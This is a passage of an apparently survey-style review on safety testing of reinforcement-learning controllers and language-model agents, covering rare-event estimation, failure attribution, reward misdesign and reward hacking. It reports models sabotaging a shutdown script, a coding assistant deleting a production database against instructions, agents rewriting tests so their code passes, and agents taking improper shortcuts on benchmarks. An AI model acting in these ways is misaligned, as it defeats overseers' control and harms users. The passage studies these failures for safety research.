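Uesato and colleagues wanted to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Random testing needed 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for Humanoid, while importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

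The researchers also compared 50 versions of a Humanoid controller from different points in its training. Of these, 36 never failed in the full set of random tests, so those tests could not show which of the 36 was most reliable. Using the guided estimates, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing was likely to select. The final version was not the most reliable, so more training did not always mean fewer catastrophic failures.

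Guided search is poor at finding failures that occur in the finished controller but not in earlier versions. If earlier versions always fell forward and the final one falls only backward, the predictor has no basis for selecting the starts that lead to a backward fall. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires the failures of earlier and final versions to be related, as they found in both of their tasks.

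### Rare events on the road

Failures are also rare in driving tests. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Most driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful parts from the training data. Mcity, a vehicle-testing center at the University of Michigan, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what remained.

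They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. They also tested a real car, surrounded by virtual traffic, on highway and urban test tracks. Before training starts, the method needs a rule for deciding which moments are relevant to safety. If the rule discards the early stages of a dangerous situation, the simulated drivers can't learn to create it.

Other researchers have treated the search as a learning problem. To estimate the probability of rare events, the 2022 paper *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* derives methods that closely resemble the standard ones for training controllers. In effect, while one program learns to drive a car, another learns which sequences of events are likely to make the car crash.

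A learner that receives a signal only after a crash has little to learn from. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes risk fields to give more frequent guidance. A risk field assigns a level of danger to the space around a vehicle, so the learner receives a signal long before a collision. However, the designers have to decide what counts as danger. If their field leaves out a hazard, such as a load that shifts in a sharp turn, the extra guidance won't help the learner find it.

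### How much a clean record proves

If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/N, so after N trials without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. For example, 1,000 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of 0.3%.

The rule explains why random testing worked so badly for Humanoid. With a failure rate of one in 110,000, a tester needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, more than the controller needed for training.

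It also limits what the experiments on safety margins can show. In Grushin and colleagues' best result, the measured drop stayed within the 95th percentile curve at all 200 test moments, which is still consistent with a true exceedance rate of 1.5%. Their 2023 paper suggested that users who worry about missed dangers could choose a 1% exceedance rate instead of 5%, and left a detailed study of higher confidence levels to future work.

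To support a much lower rate, such as one in a million, an analyst would need three million test moments without an exceedance. Grushin and colleagues' computer measured about 4,000 moments a week, so it would take about 14 years to measure that many. The analyst also cannot read a more extreme percentile off the existing chart. The chart is based on fewer than 1,000 moments, so its one-in-a-million level depends almost entirely on the shape of the smoothing curve.

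In aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A 5% exceedance rate counts moments when the table understates the loss, most of which will not end in an accident. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% rate means 1,800 such moments an hour. To meet the aviation target, the chance of catastrophe at each of those moments would have to average less than one in 1.8 trillion, even if every other moment were perfectly safe. The safety margin provides no evidence that the chance is that low.

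Flight tests can't show that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, that would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or 82 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components and the number of backups. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But three copies of the same learned controller are not independent, since they would probably make the same mistake in the same situation.

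The target for road vehicles is less demanding but still hard to verify. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was about as safe as American drivers. Under the 3/N rule, this gives an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take almost four years to cover that distance. If the developers change the software during that time, they can count the earlier miles as evidence for the new version only by showing that the change did not affect safety.

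Guided search can reduce the number of trials, but the 3/N rule no longer applies because the starts are not a random sample of normal use. If 1,000 guided trials produce no failures, the controller may be very safe, or the search may have missed the starts that lead to failure. The second explanation is less likely if the same search finds failures in a controller with a known fault.

Guided search could also produce many failures of more reliable controllers to test the alarm on, which the Beamrider experiment lacked. For the median Humanoid controller, a million random episodes would produce about nine falls, while guided search would find 100 in about 3,300 episodes. The analyst could then check whether the safety margin was small in the seconds before each fall. Because the search favors certain starts, the share of falls preceded by a warning might be different in normal use. Weighting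 each fall as in importance sampling would correct for this, as long as the search covers every kind of fall.

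## Language-model agents, whose errors are seldom random

A *language-model agent* carries out a task by writing text. Some of that text is tool calls, commands that search the web, edit files or issue refunds, and the results come back to the model as text. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. The expected reward drop applies to such an agent in principle, because it has a policy and takes actions, but an analyst first has to decide what counts as a random action.

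### Random text and random tool calls

An agent that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of producing a given five-token command, such as one that deletes a folder. At a billion attempts per second, producing that command would take about 300 million years on average. Many commands do harm, but even if there were a trillion of that length, the chance of producing one of them would be only 1 in 10¹³. Random tokens almost always form nonsense, so they rarely produce the error people fear, which is a well-formed command that does the wrong thing.

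The reward an agent loses by outputting nonsense depends on how the software around the model responds. If the software returns an error message and lets the agent try again, the loss is close to zero at every step. If it ends the task, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned, whether it was about to read a file or erase a customer database, so the loss doesn't identify the dangerous steps in either case.

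Choosing at random among well-formed tool calls is more sensible, but the result depends heavily on the list of tools. If one tool in 20 deletes records, a random choice selects it 5% of the time, even in situations where the agent would use it once in 10,000 times.

Random sequences of calls also look nothing like the sequences agents produce. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced ag, records from 12 public datasets to sequences drawn from 6 to 42 action types, and mapped which type follows which. The maps fitted almost all real sequences that had not been used to build them. On the datasets tested, they rejected every uniformly random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose order had been shuffled. A burst of random calls therefore puts an agent in situations it would rarely create itself.

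### Resampling a step from the model

An analyst can have the model write a step again, rather than drawing from all possible actions, and see whether the outcome changes. But the expected drop in reward from resampling is zero at every step, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero under that policy. Researchers who resample therefore measure how much the outcome varies rather than how much it worsens.

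Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a mathematics problem. They calculated the *counterfactual importance* of each sentence as follows:

1. Keep the text before the sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Do the same with the sentence included.
3. From the first set, keep only continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
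4. Compare the two distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ.

The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per solution. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

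In an older test, however, researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, and calculations seemed to matter most. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, in which case resampling the calculation changes little. If the same is true of agents, a supervisor should check the plan to clear out a folder as well as the command that deletes the folder.

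Counterfactual importance measures how much a sentence changes a model's answers, regardless of whether they get better or worse. Suppose a model gives one of two answers and is right half the time without a certain sentence. The sentence's importance is 0.51 whether it raises the success rate to 90% or lowers it to 10%. To find dangerous steps, an analyst would have to measure changes in outcomes instead of answers, and weight the outcomes by the harm they do.

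The method also requires about 14,400 continuations for an average solution, and for an agent with tools, each one needs a fresh copy of the files, accounts and websites involved. Even then, if 100 continuations pass without a disaster, the chance of one could still be 3%.

A model may also repeat an idea after the analyst has removed it. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this *resilience* and proposes a stricter measure that counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. Suppose an agent writes a sentence planning to delete a folder, and whenever the analyst resamples that sentence, the same plan appears two sentences later. The original measure rates the sentence as unimportant, even though the plan determines the outcome and is the hardest part of the agent's behavior to change.

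### Separating a choice from later luck

An outcome can vary because the agent chose a different action or because of what happened afterward. To separate the two, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, drew several actions at the same point, then held each action fixed and ran the rest of the task several times. The total variance of the reward is the variance between the actions' average rewards plus the average variance that remains when the action is fixed.

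For example, suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions and succeeds 60% of the time, so the variance in its success is 0.24. If each action succeeds 60% of the time, all of the variance comes from luck. If one action always succeeds and the other succeeds 20% of the time, the variance is still 0.24, but 0.16 of it comes from the choice of action.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In one type, a tool the agent needs is missing in the first turn and becomes available in the second, so the agent has to wait a turn before using it. With the model Gemma, the variance due to the choice of action was 0.027 in the second turn and 0.010 in the first. Training on the second turn raised the success rate from 14% to 28.3%, while training on the first lowered it to 9.5%.

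In another type of task, the user leaves out a piece of information. For these tasks, the method selected the earlier turn. Training on that turn raised success from 43.5% to 47.3%, while training on the later turn raised it to 44.5%. With 200 test tasks, that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

Like the measure of Shen and colleagues, this one uses the agent's own probabilities, so it misses a harmful call that the agent makes every time. The rewards in these experiments measured only task success, so a harmful side effect did not change the reward unless it made the task fail.

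### Finding the step that decided a failure

Another approach is to start from a failed run and look for the mistake that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several, they select the earliest. Unlike resampling, this method compares the agent's action with a correct one, so it can detect a mistake that the agent would make every time.

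The comparison assumes that every step after the correction is also correct, much as the bound uTε in imitation learning assumes that an expert takes over. Taken literally, this assumption makes even a trivial first mistake decisive, because a run with no further mistakes would succeed. In practice, the people who labeled the failures also judged how serious each mistake was.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 labeled failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes each, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

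Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to find the decisive step. It read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table shows how often it picked the right step when it did not know the correct answer to the original question. Records from the automatically generated systems had at most ten steps, while those from the hand-built system had up to 130.

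| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated systems, all three methods did worse than guessing. The paper's main figure, 14.2%, is the step-by-step method's average over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer. Random guessing averages 11.6% over the same cases. GPT-4o was much better at naming the agent responsible, scoring 53.5% with the best method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) keeps the same target, the earliest step whose error causes the failure, and treats naming the agent as a separate, coarser test.

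Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, looked for the last critical step instead of the first. They paired a successful and an unsuccessful run of the same web task and searched backward for a point where the two runs were in similar situations but took different actions. A language model's judgment of why the run had failed helped them choose among the candidates. They found about 4,500 critical steps, some from pairs in which both runs succeeded but one took a detour. Training on these steps with a new algorithm raised success by 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points across three benchmarks and two model sizes. The gain comes from the steps and the algorithm together.

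Suppose an agent's first mistake is entering the wrong date for a flight at step 3, and it fails to notice the error on the review page at step 9. If another run reached the same page with the same error and corrected it, the last critical step is step 9. A developer who wants to prevent the error needs to find the first mistake, while a supervisor who wants to stop the booking needs to find the last critical step.

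Both methods count a run as a failure only if the agent fails its assigned task. If an agent books the right flight but publishes the customer's passport number in the process, the run counts as a success and has no decisive error.

### Scattered and systematic failures

Resampling can reveal a mistake only if the model sometimes avoids it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of capable models is of this scattered kind. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into two parts:

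error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

The coding test scores a program by the unit tests it passes. If the model's code passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance's share of the error is p, the chance that a fresh attempt would pass. A high share across a set of tasks means that many of the failures would disappear on a second try.

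The tests covered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, coding tasks, and questions about a model's own safety. In all of them, variance made up a larger share of the error where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar.

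As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small models learned to imitate a program that minimizes a function, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

Averaging attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number. An agent can average draft answers, but it can't do the same with an email it has already sent.

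The results are limited to tasks in which Hägele and colleagues believed the training objective matched the intended one. Where the two differ, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably. They did the research in summer 2025, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini that newer ones have since replaced.

### Objections to the result

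In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, some critics objected to the word "incoherence" because a model can make very few errors and still score as highly incoherent if those errors are scattered. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended the finding about length as extremely robust, but called the relationship with model size complex.

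*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the original paper's experiments do not settle its conclusion, because they sort questions by how much reasoning the model used. Splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model that is already confused may write more.

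*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers can vary for reasons other than incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. As an example, the paper cites work in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. Most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

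To exclude these causes, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, and depending on the model, they gave a single position on 71% to 94% of questions.

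This makes it less likely that capable models contradict themselves on simple matters, but it does not refute the finding about long tasks, because the questions needed no tools and little reasoning. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they state that it does not prove these models coherent.

### What this implies for random deviation

Suppose an agent reaches a point where it can take 20 possible actions. One causes a loss of 100, and the others cause no loss. The table compares three measures as the agent becomes more likely to take the harmful action. The last column uses an action known to be safe as its reference.

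| Chance that the agent takes the harmful action | Drop for one uniformly random action | Standard deviation when the agent resamples | Average loss compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | −45 | 50 | 50 |
| 99.9% | −94.9 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| 100% | −95 | 0 | 100 |

The uniform drop is positive only while the agent is nearly safe, so it indicates how much reward the agent could lose through a lapse. Resampling works best when failures are scattered. Resampling gives the same value for an agent that almost never does harm as for one that almost always does, so telling them apart requires the comparison with a safe action.

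If most failures on long tasks are scattered, resampling should find many of the critical steps. For systematic failures, the analyst needs a reference from outside the agent, such as a human correction. A second language model may not be independent enough. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that large models' errors are becoming more alike.

An agent's failures may differ between runs but still be consistent within a run, because the agent reads its own earlier text and can build on a mistake. One of the researchers noted in the online discussion that their study had not measured this. When an agent builds on its mistakes, successive errors are correlated, so a burst of independent random actions is a poor model of them.

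A measure that works when tested on models with deliberately induced faults may be detecting scattered failures rather than systematic misbehavior. Researchers produce these models by training a normal model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Graham and colleagues found that the resulting models were much less consistent than the originals. When asked to describe itself 20 times, one of them gave five incompatible identities.

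### Success, consistency and severity

An average success rate does not distinguish random from systematic failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails on the other. Retrying usually helps the first agent. It never helps the second, but a tester can find the task that agent fails and avoid assigning it.

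Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of its runs that succeed, so it is 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

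Consistency was low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall score, which also covered robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though the models had become much more accurate.

The stated confidence of recent models matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, it had not become better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. An alarm based on an agent's own confidence would have to make that distinction.

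Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to check the τ-bench runs for violations such as wrong charges, unauthorized changes and missing identity checks. Unlike the methods for locating critical steps, this check counts some kinds of harm separately from failure at the task. The most recent models had far fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

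The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues kept this score out of the overall average because averaging it with the other figures would hide a rare disaster. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions.

The safety score is still an average, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations in 1%. The severity scale also stops at 1, so no event can count for more than four minor ones. Each model is tested on 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs in total. If none of them contains a severe violation, the true rate could still be about 2.3%, or higher if repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

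## Whether lost reward measures harm: audits and experiments

Rabanser and colleagues counted violations separately from task success. The expected reward drop includes no such count, so it will miss any harm that designers leave out of the reward function or penalize only slightly.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, all from 2020 or earlier. They worked out the reward function in detail for ten of them, usually with help from the papers' authors, because only one paper had described its task thoroughly.

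They applied eight checks. Five detect errors: rewards for a style of driving instead of its results, rankings that people would disagree with, too much tolerance for risk, loopholes that a program can learn to exploit, and missing outcomes. The other three cover warning signs: two terms that count the same outcome, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

At least 13 of the 19 reward functions encouraged a style of driving. One penalized lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The researchers judged that all ten of the detailed functions omitted something important, such as the passengers' experience or the effects on people outside the car, though they call this judgment subjective. All eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them until the program drove satisfactorily.

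To check the rankings, Knox and colleagues compared three outcomes: the car arrives, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. They could calculate returns for nine reward functions, and seven of these gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. The table shows the undiscounted returns for five of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
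| Cross an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Drive through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Drive around a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Drive in a city (CARLA simulator) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Drive on a highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |

The paper gives −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the terms it lists add up to −2,342, which also fits its later results.

Under the CARLA reward, the car earns 1 point per meter, loses 0.00002 points for a total wreck, and loses another 2 for leaving the lane. If it leaves the lane and crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route, it therefore gets 502 fewer points than if it had arrived, nearly all of them for the distance not driven. If it does so 10 meters from the end, it gets about 12 fewer. Measured by the expected reward drop without discounting, the first crash would be about 40 times as serious as the second, even if both killed a pedestrian.

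### One calculation in full

The intersection task comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and waiting score equally:

1. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
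3. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps and returns −1.
4. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting score equally when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835.
5. At that rate, there are about 5.06 successful crossings for each crash. Adding half a crossing for the crash itself and multiplying by the 20-meter path gives 0.11 km per collision.

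Under this reward function, driving scores better than waiting even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. The function for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of 1.02 km per collision.

Human drivers go much farther between crashes. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their sixties had one every 668,000 km. Knox and colleagues assumed that a drunk teenager crashes 37 times as often as a sober one, which works out to one crash every 3,000 km. They write that the strictest function would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, though these figures give a ratio closer to 3,000.

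The comparison is rough because police reports omit many minor collisions, and a kilometer through intersections or crowds is more dangerous than an average kilometer of road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of thousands.

The break-even point also depends on settings unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at intersections where the view was blocked. Waiting then loses 3 points, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving scores better than waiting even when only 65% of crossings succeed. Driving can therefore outscore waiting at a higher crash rate where the driver can see less.

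A crash halfway returns 10.9 points less than a successful crossing, so an operator who tolerates an expected reward drop of 1 point would allow random actions to add a 9% chance of such a crash.

### Newer driving rewards

The same arithmetic applies to more recent reward functions. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which it may continue. A car that hits another car once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for never moving.

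*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets rewards of 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Under these rewards alone, driving scores better than staying put unless more than 62.5% of trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian. A separate limit on risk could still make the car cautious, but the expected drop in reward would not reflect that limit.

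Designers sometimes vary the penalty on purpose. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which each driver has its own randomly chosen collision penalty. For a collision at 10 meters per second, the penalty ranges from 0 to 2, while reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. This produces a useful variety of drivers, including some that largely ignore collisions. It also means the same crash could reduce one driver's reward by 2 and another's by 0.02.

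Rewards for driving style remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for steering smoothly and keeping the car aligned with the road. It also mentions a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

A better-designed reward can reduce crashes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added risk terms to the reward, which lowered the collision rate at one traffic density from 42.5% to 35.5%, still more than a third of runs.

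### Agents that score well by doing the wrong thing

These audits examine reward functions on paper. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on deliberately flawed rewards to see how the programs would behave. They used four simulations: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and one or more substitutes to train on, with nine substitutes in all. Each substitute gave the right goals the wrong weights, measured a goal in the wrong way, or measured it in only part of the simulation.

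As the programs' neural networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine substitute rewards. In four of these cases, the behavior changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the substitute reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. This left their passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

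The harm in such behavior can depend on whose interests count. In the diabetes simulation, the substitute reward was based on the patient's health risk and the true reward on the patient's expected cost, though many doctors would prefer the substitute. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit.

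The substitute and true rewards usually rose and fell together across a program's runs, even after training. The correlation was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time. So a developer may check that reward and harm move in opposite directions in ordinary runs and still end up with a program that increases both.

Recent work on language models has found a similar effect of size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited flaws in its reward only 8% of the time, and that frequent exploitation appeared only in models that could also predict what the automated evaluator would accept. But better prediction did not always mean more exploitation. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at predicting the evaluator, yet it exploited the flaws 48% of the time, less often than the other instruction-tuned models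 of similar size.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language-model agents tools and tasks that they could complete with improper shortcuts, such as changing a constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. This suggests that the additional training encouraged shortcuts, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. The survey also warns against pooling different kinds of exploitation into one rate, since tampering with a test differs from neglecting a quality that nobody measured.

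In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents moved around small grid worlds where the score they could see left out a safety objective. Without training on these tasks, leading models earned high scores but did poorly on the safety objective. Reinforcement learning did not correct this. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

### Why the drop gives no warning

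The ramp shows what happens to the expected reward drop when the harmful action is also the rewarded one. Suppose 20 cars travel on the highway at 30 meters per second while one car waits on the ramp, so the average speed is 28.6. If the waiting car merges and all 21 cars slow to 27, the average is 27. Any random action that leads the car to merge therefore reduces the reward, and the resulting positive drop indicates that the car should stay where it is. If a short burst of random actions does not make the car merge, the drop is close to zero and the safety margin is wide. The operator does not learn in either case that a passenger is stuck.

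The drop would have been negative whenever random actions freed the car if it had been calculated with Pan and colleagues' true reward. But an operator who had that reward could have trained the controller on it instead.

A large drop can still expose harmful behavior by accident. Suppose a coding agent cannot solve a problem and rewrites the test so that its program passes. If the agent has only one chance to do this, a random action at that step would lose the whole reward and trigger an alarm, and a supervisor who looked would see the cheating. If the agent could rewrite the test just as easily one step later, the drop would be close to zero and would not trigger the alarm.

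Pan and colleagues tried a different kind of detector, which compares a program's action probabilities with those of a smaller program that people have checked. They measured how often each detector scored a harmful program higher than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

An analyst could also calculate the drop under several reward functions and use the largest result. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains programs against a set of plausible rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true one. Calculating the drop this way would help only if at least one of the reward functions penalized the harm.

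### A separate count of harm

Designers can also count harm separately from the reward. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, each step produces a reward and a *cost*, and the program maximizes its expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.01 allows a fall in at most 1% of runs on average.

An analyst can also measure how much random actions raise the expected cost. At the ledge, this increase equals the added probability of a fall, whether the designers score a fall at −20 or 5. The expected cost under the controller's own policy is useful too, because it is 1 once the controller has stepped off the ledge, when random actions no longer make any difference.

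Even with separate costs, designers must still choose what to count. A cost for collisions would not include the passenger stuck on the ramp. The limit also applies to an average, so it can miss a rare disaster, as the expected reward drop can.

A common training method multiplies the measured harm by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while harm is above a set limit and falls while harm is below it, so designers choose how much harm is acceptable instead of choosing the size of the penalty.

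Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler signal in *Arrive and Survive*, a single bit that records whether a run ended in failure. They worked with *contrastive reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to reach goals by treating the states it later reached as examples of success. If a robot falls after ten steps, the standard method gives the states before the fall the same total weight as the states in a long, safe run. With a discount factor of 0.99, those ten states should have only 9.6% of the weight of an endless run, so the method exaggerates their value about tenfold.

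To correct this, Li and colleagues trained a small network to estimate each action's *survival mass*, the probability that the robot will not have failed by a randomly chosen future step, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. They gave short runs less weight in training and added the logarithm of the survival mass to each action's score. Adding the logarithm accounted for most of the improvement.

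They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, two of them adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to the Safety Gym benchmark. The table shows three of the larger gains, in steps out of 1,000.

| Task | Steps at the goal, standard method | Steps at the goal, with survival mass |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, reach a goal | 277 | 684 |
| Human-like robot, reach a goal | 22 | 266 |
| Human-like robot, avoid pitfalls | 8 | 474 |

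Average survival time and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The share of runs in which the robot reached its goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five. When Li and colleagues varied the weight of the survival term from 0.2 to 5, more weight generally produced longer survival, but its effect on reaching goals depended on the task.

The survival estimate might also make a good alarm. It is available in real time and does not depend on a designed reward. It should be low in a dead end close to failure, even though the expected reward drop there can be zero. In four tasks with a humanoid robot, it rose during training along with actual survival time, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it falls before individual accidents. A single survival bit cannot distinguish a stumble from a collision with a person, and the method misses harm that does not end the run.

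### Whether a large penalty is enough

In principle, designers can make a single reward favor safer policies by setting a large enough penalty for catastrophe, provided that they can name the catastrophe and the simulator can detect it. Suppose that ordinary reward differs by at most B between any two policies, and that a safer policy reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least δ. Without discounting, the safer policy always scores higher if the penalty exceeds B/δ. If B is 100 and δ is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 100 million. The larger the penalty, the less random actions can raise the probability of catastrophe while causing only a small drop in reward.

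The required penalties can be much larger than those in use. To match the sober 16- and 17-year-olds, the car at the intersection would have to make 5.6 million successful crossings per crash. Each success scores 1.8 points more than waiting, so the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million, rather than the actual 10, for driving and waiting to break even at that rate.

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) describes choosing a penalty as a balance, since an overly protective penalty limits the benefit of using the system and one that is too lenient increases the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. At that value, a delivery that earns $10 breaks even if its risk of causing a death is about one in 1.2 million. This gives designers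 a reason for their choice of penalty, but they still have to put a price on every other harm.

A huge penalty can also prevent a program from learning. Early in training, a car might crash in 10% of its crossings. With a penalty of 10 million, each attempt would lose a million points on average, while waiting would lose 1. The car would learn to wait and get no more practice at crossing. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a competent driver or raising the penalty gradually during training.

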